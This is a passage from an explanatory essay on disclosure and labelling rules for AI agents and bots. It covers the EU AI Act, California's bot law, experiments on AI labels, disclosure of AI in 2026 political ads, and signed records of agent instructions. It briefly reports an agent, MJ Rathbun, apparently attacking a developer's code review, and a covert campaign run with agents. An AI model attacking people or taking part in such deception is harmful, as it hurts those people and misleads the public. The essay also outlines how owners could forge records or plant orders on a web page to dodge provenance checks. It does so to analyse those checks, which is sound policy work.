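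Article 50 could apply to the campaign even if it was run from outside the EU. The article covers deployers outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will use the output, and the European Commission gives posting deepfakes on the open internet as an example. A lawyer could argue that the campaign's comments about American power bills don't meet this condition because they were aimed at Americans. A regulator would also first have to find the contractor, which was hiding behind VPNs and false names.

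If the contractor had obeyed, each comment from a supposed American mother would have carried the words "AI-generated". A reader could still reasonably think that a real mother in Ohio had asked a chatbot to help her complain about her bill. The label would have been true, but it would not have corrected the important deception about who was complaining and how many of them there were.

The labeling duty might not apply to the Larkspur posts. The guidelines exclude ordinary advertising text from it, except for claims about subjects such as health or consumer safety. A company that hires an advertising agency without controlling how the agency uses AI isn't a deployer. If the contractor's agents answered people's replies, whoever provided the agents would have a duty to inform people that they were interacting with AI. Other consumer law might cover the hidden payment.

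MJ Rathbun identified itself as an AI agent, so it met the basic requirement, but Shambaugh still didn't know its operator's name. The guidelines list coding agents among the systems that must disclose that they are AI, and an agent that comments on a person's code review is clearly interacting with that person. But the duty falls on the provider, and it isn't obvious who provides an OpenClaw agent. The exemption for free and open-source software covers components but not complete AI systems. OpenClaw needs an outside model and gets its persona from its owner, so its developers could claim they supply only a component.

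The operator might have no obligations as a deployer. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* excludes a person who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media in a personal capacity, unless they regularly profit from it. Someone who runs a coding agent as an anonymous "social experiment" could claim the same exclusion.

The guidelines also exempt researchers who build a system solely to study whether people can tell it from a human in conversation. A repeat of the Zurich experiment on Reddit might qualify, although research ethics rules would still apply.

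### California's bot law

California's law is older and much narrower. It took effect on July 1, 2019, and the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* is short enough to take apart. A person breaks it by using a bot to communicate with someone in California online, but only if all of the following are true:

- the person intends to mislead the other party about the bot's artificial identity
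- the purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication
- the aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election

Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot avoids liability under the law. The operator doesn't have to give a name or reveal any instructions given to the bot. The law also exempts the platforms.

Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) quotes the law's definition of a bot, an automated account whose posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". Legislators wrote this definition when bots mostly ran fixed scripts, and it fits agents badly. An owner who writes a persona and adds a line to the checklist has arguably caused every post that follows. If a court agreed, the more closely an operator directed an agent, the less likely the agent would be to count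 as a bot. Truth Terminal might have fallen outside the definition for this reason during the months when Ayrey was choosing its posts.

The marketers behind two of Moltbook's viral posts might have met the commercial condition, since they had something to sell. They would still not have broken this law, because they wanted readers to believe a bot was posting and so weren't hiding a bot's artificial identity. The law doesn't cover the data-center campaign for other reasons, since staff ran the accounts and public anger about electricity prices isn't a vote in an election. The second reason would no longer apply if the campaign targeted a local ballot measure on a data center. The law doesn't cover MJ Rathbun either, because it disclosed that it was an agent, was selling nothing and sought no votes.

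The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), introduced by Assembly Member Lori Wilson, would have revised all the main sections of the law. The Assembly passed it 77 to 2 in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it back on August 29, and LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) lists no later action.

Section 17941 sets no penalty of its own and requires nobody to report violations, so there is no obvious place to find a count of enforcement cases. Enforcement would also be difficult, because a prosecutor would have to prove both what the operator wanted readers to believe about the bot and what the operator was trying to achieve.

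### What labels do to readers

AI labels made people more skeptical in some experiments and changed nothing in others. Differences in what the researchers asked people explain much of this apparent disagreement.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a representative sample of British adults and varied whether a text carried an AI label and whether it argued for one side or presented both. The label made people rate the information as less accurate. This effect did not differ significantly between one-sided and two-sided texts, and the label had "limited broader effects", in the words of the full title.

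*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested whether labels affect how persuasive a message is. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly assigned participants to be told that an expert AI model wrote it, that a human policy expert wrote it, or nothing about its author. The label made no significant difference to how much the message changed people's views.

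Both results can be right, because a reader can trust a text less for being machine-written and still find its argument convincing. Whether readers believe a factual claim depends on how much they trust its source, but they can judge an argument about college sports on its merits. The American label also described the model as an expert, and a plain "AI-generated" label might have made the text less persuasive.

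The American result also leaves room for a small effect. If the three groups were about equal, each had some 534 people, and the margin of error on a simple comparison of two groups would be

1.96 × √(2 ÷ 534) ≈ 0.12 standard deviations

The study is good evidence that labels don't cancel persuasion, but it can't show that their effect is exactly zero. A more precise design would narrow the range of plausible effects.

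A label's effect also depends on its content. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research that compared labels describing how a post was made with labels warning that it could mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels that gave only the AI origin had little effect on people's intentions to share or otherwise engage with a post, while warnings discouraged sharing more effectively. This is unsurprising, since AI origin is weak evidence that a post is false, and people share posts for many reasons besides accuracy.

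*Unspectacular Feed* summarizes an experiment in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated images, as intended. But the labels also made participants more doubtful of true claims that came with a labeled image and, more worryingly, more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, which had no label. Participants were treating the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) explains how earlier research could miss these effects. One previous experiment had used only images that were both AI-generated and misleading, so every drop in belief looked like a success.

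*Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person or organization that disclosed it, whether or not disclosure was required. This gives even honest operators a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

### How many political ads carried a label

Political ads in the 2026 US midterms give some idea of how often people disclose AI use. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks election advertising, had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI, on which advertisers had spent about $137 million. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that only 27% of the ads contained a disclaimer.

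The 73% of ads without disclaimers didn't necessarily break the law, because there is no federal requirement and only 30 states have some kind of rule. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, connect the missing disclaimers to that patchwork. The ads also use AI in very different ways. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, describes some that used AI in place of stock footage of a handshake and one that invented a monologue for James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. Measuring compliance properly would require checking each ad against the law of the state where it ran.

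The count probably makes disclosure look more common than it was. The Wesleyan Media Project's September release, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), explains that the group found ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers. Ads with disclaimers were therefore easy to find, but the group found unlabeled ads only if a journalist had noticed them or its own staff thought they looked artificial.

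By September the group had found 164 ads, of which about 51 (31%) had a disclaimer. By October it had found 220, of which about 59 had one. If the later list includes all the earlier ads, only 8 or 9 of the 56 new ones, or about 15%, carried a disclaimer. Campaigns may have become less open as the election approached, or the researchers may have become better at finding unlabeled ads. In September, unlabeled ads made up 69% of the ads but 78% of the spending, so campaigns spent about 60% more on each unlabeled ad than on each labeled one.

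Political campaigns are probably among the easier groups to regulate, since they buy advertising through known channels and have reputations to protect. Anonymous operators have neither constraint, so they are likely to disclose less often.

When few machine-made posts are labeled, the absence of a label on a post is little evidence that a person wrote it. If 300 of 1,000 posts come from a model and 27% of those are labeled, 219 unlabeled machine posts remain among 700 human ones. An unlabeled post then has a 24% chance of being machine-made, not much lower than the 30% chance for any post. If operators labeled 95% of their machine-made posts, the chance would fall to about 2%. Readers could then reasonably rely on a missing label, but the few operators who deceptively left their posts unlabeled would benefit most from that trust.

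### When people pose as machines

Both laws are aimed at machines that pass for people, but on Moltbook people posed as AI agents. Article 50 requires disclosure of AI systems and their output, but not of a person behind a supposed AI. California's law covers people who mislead others by hiding that a bot is artificial. Someone who used a staged post to sell a worthless token might be committing ordinary fraud, but a prank manifesto would be hard to cover under any disclosure rule.

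An "AI-generated" label would have made the staged posts more convincing. The post that Karpathy shared was interesting only because a machine had supposedly asked for privacy. An official-looking label would have given the site's endorsement to a person pretending to be a bot. The "verified" mark that posts get through Moltbook's lobster puzzle could mislead readers in the same way.

An AI label can be accurate and still mislead readers. Suppose an owner tells their agent to write a plan for overthrowing humanity, and the agent does so. A label saying that an AI wrote the plan would be true, but it would encourage readers to think the agent came up with the idea, because it leaves out the owner's instruction.

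The label experiments tested texts and images for which a machine origin is neutral or a drawback. They therefore offer little guidance on posts about machine consciousness, whose whole appeal is that a machine wrote them. The GOAT coin's price fell when buyers doubted that an AI was writing Truth Terminal's posts, which gives some idea of how much a machine origin can be worth.

### Signed records of instructions

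If the missing fact is the instruction, software could record it. OpenClaw already does this partly through its private transcripts, but an owner can edit them.

A signed record would make later edits detectable. Each time an agent posted, its software would store the text of the post, the time, what triggered the run, and fingerprints of the owner's latest instructions, the personality file and the checklist. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from a text. Changing one letter changes the code, and nobody can practically work backward from the code to the text. The software would then sign the record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key could confirm that nobody had altered it since.

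Publishing only fingerprints, the codes computed from an agent's instructions, meets much of the privacy objection. An agent's prompt can include its owner's email and calendar, which nobody should have to publish. If a post becomes controversial, the owner can show the instructions to a journalist or a court, who can recompute the codes and see whether they match. Short instructions need extra protection, because a stranger could compute the codes for "post something" and thousands of similar phrases until one matched. Adding a long random number to each instruction before computing its code, and keeping that number private, prevents this.

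Storing the records would cost little. At 500 bytes each, records for all 226,938 posts in Li's collection would take up about 113 megabytes, less than many phone videos. Most of the expense would come from persuading developers to agree on a format, protecting the keys, and paying people to examine the instructions behind disputed posts.

Forgery is a much more serious objection. If the signing key is on the owner's laptop, the owner can change the software and sign a false record that a timer triggered a post they typed themselves. A signature proves who signed the record and that it hasn't changed since, but not that it was true.

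AI providers could make it harder to lie about what an agent wrote on its own. When an agent uses a commercial model, the provider receives the prompt and returns the output, so it could sign a statement that the output came from that prompt. A person could no longer type a manifesto and present it as the model's unprompted work. They could still tell the model to repeat the manifesto word for word, but anyone who later saw the prompt would find that instruction.

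A determined owner could still get around this by putting the order on a web page and having the agent read it during a scheduled run, so that the agent seemed to have found it by chance. They could also run an open-weight model on their own machine, where no provider would sign anything. A provider's signature would therefore be good evidence of what went into the model but weaker evidence of who put it there. Signing would also give AI companies another reason to keep details of what their customers write.

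Operator disclosure has a more developed technical basis. The European Commission suggests using the EU's Digital Identity Wallets, which can hold electronic certificates of an agent's identity and authority. Shambaugh could have learned from such a wallet who was responsible for MJ Rathbun, but not whether that person had ordered the attack, because a certificate of authority covers what an agent may do and doesn't record the instructions it receives.

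Disclosing operators' names can also harm people with good reasons to hide. A Chinese dissident abroad who ran an agent, for instance, would be unwise to attach a legal name to it. An intermediary could hold the name and confirm only that an accountable person exists. That would protect the dissident unless someone stole the name or a court ordered the intermediary to hand it over.

Agent-only forums could make a simpler change by labeling posts with only what their operators know, for instance "Posted through an agent's account. A person may have written or requested this." Such a label needs no keys and reveals nobody's identity, and nobody would gain much by forging it because it guarantees so little. Its main weakness is that people can leave it out of screenshots, which is how Moltbook's most alarming posts spread.
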